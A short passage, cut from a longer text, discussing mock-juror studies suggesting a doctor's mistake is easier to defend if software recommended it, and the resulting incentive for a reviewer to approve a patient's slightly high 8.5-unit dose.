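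The participants read short summaries and did not deliberate with other jurors, and neither study involved software that advises patients directly. But both suggest that a doctor's mistake is easier to defend in court if the software recommended it. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to approve Carol's 8.5 units even if the dose looks slightly high.
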